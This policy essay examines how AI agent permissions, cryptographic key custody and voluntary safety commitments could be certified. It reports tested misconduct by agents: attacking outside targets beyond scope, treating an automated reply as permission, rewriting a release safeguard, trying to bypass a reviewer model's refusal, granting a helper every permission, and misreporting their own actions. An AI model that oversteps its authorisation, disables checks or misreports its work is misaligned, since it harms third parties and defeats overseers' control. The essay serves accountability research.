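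European law imposes some limits that developers can't change. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. The GDPR also limits the purposes for which a company may use data, even when the company relies on a legal ground other than consent. A company that collected Ana's calendar to book a hotel couldn't freely reuse it to target advertisements. Serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

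The GDPR covers only personal data, and many of an agent's actions involve none. For example, an agent that deleted a company's test software might not break any data-protection rule.

The EU's payment rules come closer to Ana's permission. Since September 2019, a regulation under the second Payment Services Directive has required banks and other payment providers to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to a specific amount and payee. The provider must show the customer both. It then generates an authentication code that works only for that amount and payee.

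The regulation imposes this duty on the payment provider, which controls the money, so nobody has to inspect the AI model first. It also gives the provider a financial reason to carry out the check, because if the provider doesn't require strong authentication, the customer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

The rules are awkward for agents because "up to $200" is not a specific amount. Ana might have to approve the exact price when the agent finds a room, even at 3 a.m. Providers can skip the full check for some payments, including some small ones and those to recipients the customer has listed as trusted. These exemptions would make an agent more convenient, but they would remove the check that ties an approval to one payment.

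Other kinds of action often have no equivalent of the bank. When an agent runs a program on its developer's own computers, the developer may control the agent, the permission and the check. A rule modelled on payment law would need to require someone other than the developer to operate the check, or at least to test it.

### How agents behaved in tests

In September 2026, AISI published results from a test of whether agents stay within the scope of a task. It placed models in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and websites, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

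Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real user couldn't have authorized its actions either, because the targets belonged to somebody else.

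In an earlier set of AISI results, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets far less often when its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) with those instructions, compared with 60 of 499 (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. OpenAI attributes much of its agents' misbehaviour in coding to their eagerness to finish and their assumption that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Ana's permission instead blocks anything she hasn't allowed.

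AISI warned that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation, in which case the test could exaggerate the danger. But according to the system card, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their scope in earlier incidents. An agent that makes this mistake could do real damage.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its researchers gave the models some very hard hacking problems without the usual cyber safeguards, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding equipment. Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never attacked them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra.

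Both results may be accurate. OpenAI's test measured attacks on two planted services, while AISI's simulated targets were spread across the internet. AISI's figure also counts only completed attacks, so it depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness. OpenAI was open about the conflict. It published AISI's earlier findings and warned that its own score of zero did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra had solved a problem on which it did worse than Sol in AISI's test.

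### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has also acted on unwelcome results from its own tests. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model after internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September cited in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done.

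Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking the user and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Customers want that persistence, but Jain said it was difficult to balance with keeping an agent within its permitted scope. A developer that evaluates its own models has to weigh a safety failure against a feature it could sell.

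OpenAI held back a release for safety reasons this time, though the American state laws wouldn't have forced it to. This is good evidence that a company's assessment of its own model can stop a release. However, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after its agents broke into other organisations' systems, and it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which probably made waiting easier.

The decision shows little about the standard OpenAI applied. The press accounts give no failure rates, so an outsider can't tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly, or whether OpenAI would hold the next model to the same standard. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had tested a successor's hacking skills by early December. A certifier with published criteria would have to apply them to each version or explain why they had changed.

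### What a certificate could attest

An assessor could certify that permission checks exist and that they worked in specified tests. For Ana's permission, the assessor would repeat the four attempts, then try to reuse an old approval, send two payments at once, and pay after a cancellation. The assessor should also test whether the agent can change its own limits. In a simulation based on real coding tasks at OpenAI, a safeguard allowed releases only from an approved branch of the code. Astra rewrote the safeguard to make an exception, then attempted the release.

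No test can show that a model will never try to exceed its permission. A certificate that covers only the checks on such attempts would be the same whether the model tried rarely or often, but the number of attempts that got through would differ. Suppose the checks miss 1% of attempts. If the model tried in 0.4% of runs, the lower of the two rates in AISI's earlier results, about 40 attempts would get through in every million runs. If it tried in 29.2% of runs, about 2,920 would.

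These rates come from tests that made misbehaviour likely, so ordinary use should produce fewer attempts. But the calculation assumes that the checks fail at random, and a capable agent may search for gaps in them. A certificate would therefore need to name the model and the settings it covers.

Outsiders can already test some permission checks without a law that gives them access. A researcher can open an account with a public AI agent, set a $200 spending limit and see whether the agent can spend $201. But outsiders cannot test the agents a developer uses internally for training, research and testing unless the developer lets them in. A legal right of access is most valuable for these internal agents, because several of the worst intrusions of 2026 began in developers' internal tests.

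### When people approve too much

Both approaches rely on people to set sensible limits, which they often fail to do. An agent that asks for approval too often produces what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", in which users click "yes" without reading. Properly reading 60 requests a day at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, and many users would stop reading long before then. If the agent asks too rarely, a dangerous action may go through unnoticed.

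South and colleagues recommend that fixed rules cover routine actions and that the agent ask the user only about rare or sensitive ones. A user could describe the rules in ordinary language, and an AI model could turn them into precise permissions for the user to approve. This would save effort, but the model might misunderstand the user, and the user might miss the mistake in a long list of permissions.

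OpenAI's coding tool Codex can have a second AI model review some risky commands. In tests that began just after the reviewer had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to bypass the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Unlike a human reviewer, an AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but its approval can't replace consent from the user or the system's owner.

Overly broad permissions cause a similar problem. In another of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests in a software project. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. A permission check would then allow almost anything the helper tried, but an assessor could still truthfully report that the check worked.

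A certificate can't prove that a user read or understood a permission request. But an assessor could examine the choices the developer made for the user, such as whether a new agent starts with only the permissions it needs and how often it interrupts them during an ordinary workday. A developer could publish the same information voluntarily, but one whose agents ask for every permission at once would have little reason to publish it.

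## Custody of cryptographic keys

Ana's $200 limit protects her only while nobody else can sign permissions in her name. A thief who copied her signing key could write a permission for $20,000, and the payment service would accept it because the signature would be valid. Similarly, someone who copied the key used to sign a log could forge entries with valid signatures.

### The keys an AI developer has to protect

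The most valuable key may be the one that decrypts a model's stored weights. It is useless without the encrypted files, but a thief who had already stolen a backup of them would need nothing else. The key is also far easier to smuggle out than the files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak, while a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes long, would take about a third of a second.

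Developers also need to protect the keys that sign software. Computers can be set up to run only programs that carry the developer's signature, but anyone who steals the signing key can make a malicious program look like an official update.

Agents also use keys, because they need passwords, tokens or signed permissions to act on other companies' systems. Anyone who steals an agent's credential can do whatever the agent could do with it. Misused credentials played a part in the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

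### How companies guard a key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates a key and uses it without releasing it. A program sends the device a file, and the device returns a signature. An intruder who takes over the program can't copy the key but may still be able to get files signed. An assessor therefore needs to know both where the HSM is and who can send it requests.

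Dual control requires two people to approve each use of a key. It protects against a single dishonest or careless employee, as long as no one can bypass the second approval. RAND warns about features that let a programmer force a change through and people who edit files directly instead of using the approved tools.

Companies often create their most important keys in a "key ceremony". Participants follow a written script in a secured room, usually using equipment with no network connection, while witnesses or cameras record each step. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, holds ceremonies for the key at the top of that system and streams them online. Some of the required participants work for other organisations. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open.

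Companies also replace keys on a schedule, a practice called rotation. If a company changes a signing key every 90 days and systems stop accepting the old one, a thief can use a stolen key for 90 days at most. Rotation helps less with encrypted weights, because the old key still decrypts any copy the thief took before the change.

### Splitting a key among five holders

A threshold scheme extends dual control to a larger group. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five holders can use the key together, but two cannot.

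In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can recover it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company picks a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three holders can work out where it crosses the axis. Two holders can't, because curves through their two points could cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key.

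Shamir's method leaves the key vulnerable during use, because the holders have to reassemble it on one computer. With newer threshold signatures, each holder computes part of the signature and the whole key never exists in one place.

Suppose that a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any one holder's share in a given year, and that each theft is independent of the others. The thief needs at least three shares, and the chance of getting them is

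10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

The first term covers the ten ways of stealing exactly three shares, the second covers the theft of exactly four, and the third covers the theft of all five. A single holder would have a 5% chance of losing the key, about 43 times as high as when the key is split into shares.

Holders can also lose their shares through fire, death or a forgotten password. If three of the five lose theirs, the remaining two shares are too few for anyone to use the key. The next table assumes that each share also has a 5% chance of being lost, again independently.

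| Scheme | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| **3 of 5** | **0.12%** | **0.12%** |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A company can replace a lost signing key, but everyone who relied on the old one has to accept the new one. Losing the only key to encrypted weights could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. For its highest security level, RAND still recommends having no way to recover a lost key, because a thief could also use a recovery system.

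All these figures assume that the risks to each share are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all five shares are exposed at once, for example because someone discovers a flaw in a device that every holder uses. The chance of theft in the 3-of-5 scheme then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Adding more holders with the same device would barely reduce it.

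An assessor should therefore look for anything the holders have in common, such as an administrator who can reset all their passwords or a building where they all keep their shares. RAND's definition of independent security layers suggests testing this by assuming that all layers but one have failed and checking whether the remaining one still holds.

Splitting a key among five employees of one company may protect it well against a thief, but not against a chief executive who orders them to forge a log. Preventing such a forgery would require outsiders to hold at least three of the five shares. Involving them would be too slow for signing thousands of entries an hour but manageable for signing one daily hash.

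### Which rules mention keys

Developers' frameworks cover the protection of weights in more detail than the protection of keys. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on the rate at which data could leave its systems. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists broad measures such as access management and layered defences. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security broadly in line with RAND's levels, which do cover keys. An assessor could not learn from any of these promises how many people can use the key that decrypts a model.

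RAND based its five levels on interviews with about 30 experts, and each level adds to the one below.

| RAND level | Attackers the system should stop | What RAND recommends for keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights, with no specific rule for keys |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep all keys in a key management system and require authentication to decrypt |
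| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep keys on dedicated machines; require two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Generate the weights' key inside secure hardware and never let it out |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Keep the weights themselves inside HSM-like devices; allow no key recovery |

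In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the highest ones, and a few thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker. RAND also stressed that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims to meet SL3 has not passed an official test.

Some companies may have fallen well short of these levels. At RAND's SL2, developers keep weights off laptops, but a speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own machines.

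RAND's work has led to more detailed proposals. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national programme to reach the top security level, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach from weights to the know-how behind them. The most specific text on keys is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, written with advice from security staff at several frontier developers. Under the draft, each AI chip that handles protected weights would keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read, and would run only signed code.

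Under the draft, data travelling between sites would pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so a hidden flaw in one device would not be enough to expose the data.

Today's chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial security features for AI chips are not designed to stop physical attacks. The draft also lets a company's security chief certify the company's secure buildings, but lists as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

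State laws are much less specific. Under California's SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Levi and colleagues describe a similar clause in Illinois's SB 315, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for that state's framework duty. Both clauses mention the weights but leave key custody to the developer. A developer could comply by describing a 3-of-5 scheme or one trusted employee with a password, though publishing the second would reflect badly on the developer.

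California's incident reporting has a similar gap. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The theft of a signing key would not count under that clause unless the thief used the key to reach the weights and that access led to death or injury.

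*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published with partner agencies in 2024, recommends encrypting model weights, outputs and logs and storing the keys in a hardware security module (HSM). Organizations face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

The main American test of the hardware itself is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory tests a module, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the results and issues a certificate. At level 3 of four, which the SL5 draft requires for encryption between sites, a module must show signs of tampering and also respond to it, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they use cryptography to protect sensitive data, but no such rule covers a private AI developer's weights.

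### The closest working precedent: website certificates

Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue website certificates, have for years been subject to the kind of enforceable certification that AI developers lack. Anyone who stole one of their signing keys could impersonate any bank or email service.

The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, sets the baseline rules. A certificate authority must keep its signing keys in validated hardware and use dual control to back them up or restore them. An auditor must witness the ceremony that creates a top-level ("root") key, or review a video of it. The authority must also pass an outside audit every year.

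Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which make the main browsers and operating systems, enforce these rules. Each runs a "root programme", a list of certificate authorities that its software trusts. If an authority comes off the list, visitors to its customers' websites see a security warning instead of the page. No statute gives the companies this power, but a certificate authority can't exempt itself from the consequence.

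DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits. In July 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion that month and cancelled the certificates it found, but did not tell the public or browser makers. The fraud became public in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran asked on a public forum about a warning from Google's browser.

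Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the DigiNotar breach, counted 531 fraudulent certificates. Users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had received the false Google certificate, so someone may have been reading their email. DigiNotar kept its signing servers in a room with strong physical protection, but the intruder reached them over the office network. A single login with a weak password worked on all of them. The keys were stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), but this didn't prevent the fraud because the intruder could make the servers request signatures.

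Browser makers began to block DigiNotar on 29 August. Mozilla exempted certificates that the Dutch government used, but withdrew the exemption within days as evidence of the damage grew. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

**Symantec (2015–2017).** Google estimated that Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015, which made it too large to remove at once. That September, Google found an unauthorised certificate for its own website in the public Certificate Transparency logs. Symantec said it had improperly issued 23 test certificates. Google found more within minutes, and Symantec eventually reported over 2,500 others, mostly for unregistered domains.

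In January 2017, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found further suspicious certificates in the same logs. Symantec had let other companies approve certificates on its behalf and had supervised them poorly, relying partly on those companies' audits. Google concluded that the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec put the number at 127. Google could act without Symantec's agreement because it controlled which certificates its browser trusted. It phased out trust in the old certificates during 2018, which gave websites time to switch, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

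**Entrust (2024).** Entrust issued about 26,000 certificates that broke a technical rule and then failed to cancel them by the deadline, after years of similar lapses and promises to improve. Nobody stole a key from the company or used its certificates to spy on anyone. Members of the public questioned Entrust in Mozilla's open incident forum. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates from that November, and Mozilla followed. Entrust later sold its public certificate business.

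In all three cases, someone other than the authority's regular auditor revealed the decisive evidence: a user in Iran, a rival's engineers with a volunteer researcher, and the readers of a public forum. The auditors weren't necessarily careless, since they sampled records and procedures at intervals, while anyone could examine the public logs on any day. The annual audit was still useful because it made certificate authorities keep records and gave browser makers a minimum standard for admission.

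An audit report alone would have cost these companies little. When browsers stopped trusting them, they lost nearly all their customers for public certificates, so in the deterrence condition the lost business L far exceeded any likely fine. The browser makers could also act quickly, without proving a crime or waiting for a court. The drawback is that a few large companies decide whether others can stay in this business, sometimes including competitors. Google, for instance, runs its own certificate authority.

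The web certificate model would suit some AI keys better than others. A bank or payment network could refuse an AI agent's signed requests if the developer had poor key custody, just as a browser can refuse a certificate. But the key that decrypts a model's weights produces nothing for an outsider to refuse. Its misuse would also leave no trace in a public log, so an assessor would have to look for it inside the company.

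### Certified chips that leaked their keys

Even a careful custodian depends on hardware that somebody else designed. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which licensed laboratories examine security products, including chips, and a national authority issues the certificate. It has seven assurance levels, each requiring a more thorough examination than the last. These examinations can still miss flaws, as they did with two in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon.

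Researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced the first flaw, known as ROCA, in 2017. Infineon's software generated keys for RSA, a common encryption method, using a shortcut that left a pattern in the public half of each key. An attacker could use the pattern to calculate the secret half without physical access to the chip. The researchers estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. The affected chips had been certified under both Common Criteria and the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards.

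A threshold scheme would have offered little protection if all its holders had used affected RSA keys to approve requests, because an attacker could have broken three of those keys for about $120,000.

Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published the second flaw, EUCLEAK, in 2024. The time the chip took for one step of a calculation varied slightly with a secret number, and Roche could detect the variation in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. He used this to extract a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a popular device for secure logins. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

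EUCLEAK was much harder to exploit than ROCA. The attacker had to obtain the device, open it, and use about €11,000 worth of equipment. RAND had given YubiKeys as an example of suitable login hardware a few months earlier, and they remained far safer than a password alone. RAND also lists drilling, acid, lasers and freezing among the methods a capable state might use against secure hardware, so electromagnetic measurement fits a known type of attack.

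The eighty evaluations provided less assurance than eighty independent ones would have, because the laboratories were examining related products that contained the same Infineon code, often with similar methods, and could all miss the same flaw. An assessor of key custody should ask what would happen if a certified device turned out to be faulty, and how quickly the company could replace it.

### The cost of waiting for a certificate

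Certification can also delay the repair. NIST issued FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, but the first certificates under it did not appear until late 2022. Manufacturers have often waited more than a year for the government to review a laboratory's report. NIST planned to move certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list in September 2026, which pressured manufacturers to join the queue for review.

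A certificate applies to one version of a module. If a manufacturer fixes a security flaw, the new version may need further review before it counts as validated. Until then, a customer who must use validated products may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. For an AI developer that changes its hardware every year or two, an 18-month review could take up most of a product's useful life.

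A sensible rule would let companies install urgent repairs at once and have them reviewed afterwards. It could also set custody requirements separately from hardware requirements, because checking who holds a key doesn't require waiting for the laboratory.

### The key that Microsoft did not retire

The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key involved custody failures that examining a chip would not have revealed. Hackers linked to China obtained the key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. They could use it to forge tokens and pose as legitimate users. Because of a second flaw, Microsoft's business email service also accepted the forged tokens.

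The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported on the case in 2024. The hackers had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board called the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021. But it rotated such keys by hand, and it stopped rotating them altogether after one rotation contributed to a major outage that year. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still in use. The board found that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key, and it took months to correct a public statement that had suggested a likely explanation.

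An outsider caught this failure too. The US State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in detailed logs it had paid extra for, and told Microsoft. Customers without those logs would have been much less likely to notice the intrusion.

Microsoft's cloud services for government already had official security authorisations, so the case doesn't simply favour certification over a company's own judgement. An assessor who looked only at the business services could have overlooked the consumer system whose key gave access to them. Still, a list of every active signing key and its creation date would have exposed the problem in minutes. The board could only recommend improvements, not impose a penalty, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

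### What an outsider could check

A developer can show some of how it protects its keys without admitting an inspector. It can publish the public half of each signing key with the key's expiry date, so that anyone can check whether the developer rotates its keys on time. Many hardware security modules can also produce a signed statement that a key was generated inside the device and can't leave it. People who rely on that statement have to trust the device's manufacturer, but not the developer.

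They still wouldn't know who can make the HSM sign. An assessor could ask one employee to try signing a harmless test file alone and see whether the system blocks it. The assessor could also compare the HSM's usage log with the approvals on file, since a signature without an approval would mean someone had bypassed the second person. To check that the company could recover the key without two of its five holders, the assessor could choose which two to exclude and ask the other three to carry out a recovery.

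These tests would take days and wouldn't require access to the model's weights. A voluntary framework could include them, and a developer that protects its keys well would risk little by publishing the results. The state laws don't yet require the tests, although an Illinois auditor could carry them out if a developer had promised dual control or regular key rotation in its own framework.

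## How well companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI developers rarely publish proof that they have kept a safety promise, so outside researchers must judge from what the companies do publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined a year later. The average score was 53%.

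### Scoring the White House promises

The eight commitments don't specify what a company must do to fulfil them, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For example, they turned the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to relevant staff.

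Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements. For instance, the companies had promised to "advance" privacy without saying what would count as advancing it.

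OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Four indicators concern the labelling of AI-generated sound and images, and companies that made no models for generating either received those points automatically. The four points amount to a score of 13.3%, the same as Apple's total.

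Model-weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results, and the lower figure fits the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each, which leaves one each for Amazon and Google, so the 16 companies together met 8 of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

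A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with that score may still have protected its weights. Some signatories barely develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

High scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers had no comparable scores from before the pledge. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to advertise that anyway. Even when the study shows that a company's published conduct matches its promise, it can't show that the promise changed the conduct.

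### Which companies published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

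Publishing a document is the easiest part of the Seoul promise to keep and to check. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%.

These scores measure what each framework commits a company to do, so Anthropic's score doesn't mean that it kept a third of its promises. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company had met. They also calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median, so most companies could improve their scores a great deal by copying commitments that a competitor has already made.

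At Seoul, companies promised to set risk thresholds, but all twelve companies assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, which makes it hard to show that a company has exceeded its limit.

SaferAI helped write the framework of one of the companies it rates, G42 of Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind each score, so readers can check whether G42's score is generous.

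### Two broader indices

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

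The reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed on a C or split between B and D. The index also covers much more than promise-keeping. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A company could keep all its promises and still do badly on that indicator. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

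The other index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), used 100 indicators to score 13 companies on how open they are about their training data, computing, models and the effects of their products. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier.

Part of that fall may have occurred because the researchers added indicators and tightened others. The drop in cooperation is easier to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a transparency report, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that prepared one in 2024 but not in 2025. Some companies also stopped sharing some information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and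 carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Where the rankings agree and differ

The next table compares companies that appear in at least two of the four assessments. The "middle group" in the last column averaged 36 out of 100.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises, to end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: frameworks, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 | Wan and colleagues: transparency, 2025 |
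|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80.0% | 34% | C+ | Middle group |
| **OpenAI** | 83.3% | 33% | C | Middle group |
| **Google / Google DeepMind** | 76.7% | 20% | C | Middle group |
| **Meta** | 66.7% | 21% | D+ | Middle group |
| **Amazon** | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded | Middle group |
| **xAI** | Not a signatory | 16% | F | 14 |
| **IBM** | 53.3% | Not scored | Not graded | 95 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in the first three assessments, though not always in the same order. The assessments disagree about Google and Meta. The Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead by one percentage point. They explain that they read only the frameworks, and that Meta's contains specific threat scenarios while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute also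 counts factors such as safety research and outside testing.

IBM has the highest score in the history of the transparency index, but Wang and colleagues gave it zero for model-weight security.

The four assessments are also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed safety frameworks, although its own reviewers did the grading. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the White House study borrowed its method from an earlier edition of the index. If SaferAI overlooked a document or the shared Stanford method has a flaw, the error could appear in two of the four columns.

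### What the scores leave out

The 30 indicators drawn from the White House commitments have the same gaps as the commitments themselves. None covers audit logs or agent permissions, and only the one about limiting access to weights is closely related to key custody.

The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for how companies monitor and control the models they use internally, which overlaps with logs and permissions. But the reviewers graded it together with safety research and long-term strategy, so a low grade doesn't show whether a company's logs or its strategy is poor. No company got higher than a D+ in this combined area. The institute also says it can't assess how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

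SaferAI's criteria include information security and monitoring, but SaferAI rates only what companies commit to in documents. The transparency index likewise measures what companies disclose. None of the researchers tried to delete a log entry, exceed an agent's permissions or sign a file without a second person's approval. A developer could therefore rank first in all four assessments even if one employee could secretly alter its logs.

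Agents that companies use internally are especially hard to judge. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed how outside testing related to internal use of its models. OpenAI said outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". By then, any harm the model could do inside the company might already have happened.

### When companies rewrite their promises

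Companies can remove a commitment from a voluntary framework by revising the framework, without ever breaking the commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments. Companies often didn't list or justify the changes, so it is hard to tell whether they had learned something or lowered their standards.

xAI's revision of its framework looks particularly bad. The draft set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in cyber tests, and the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published summary of a model's tests. This was closer to breaking a promise than to revising one, because the company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

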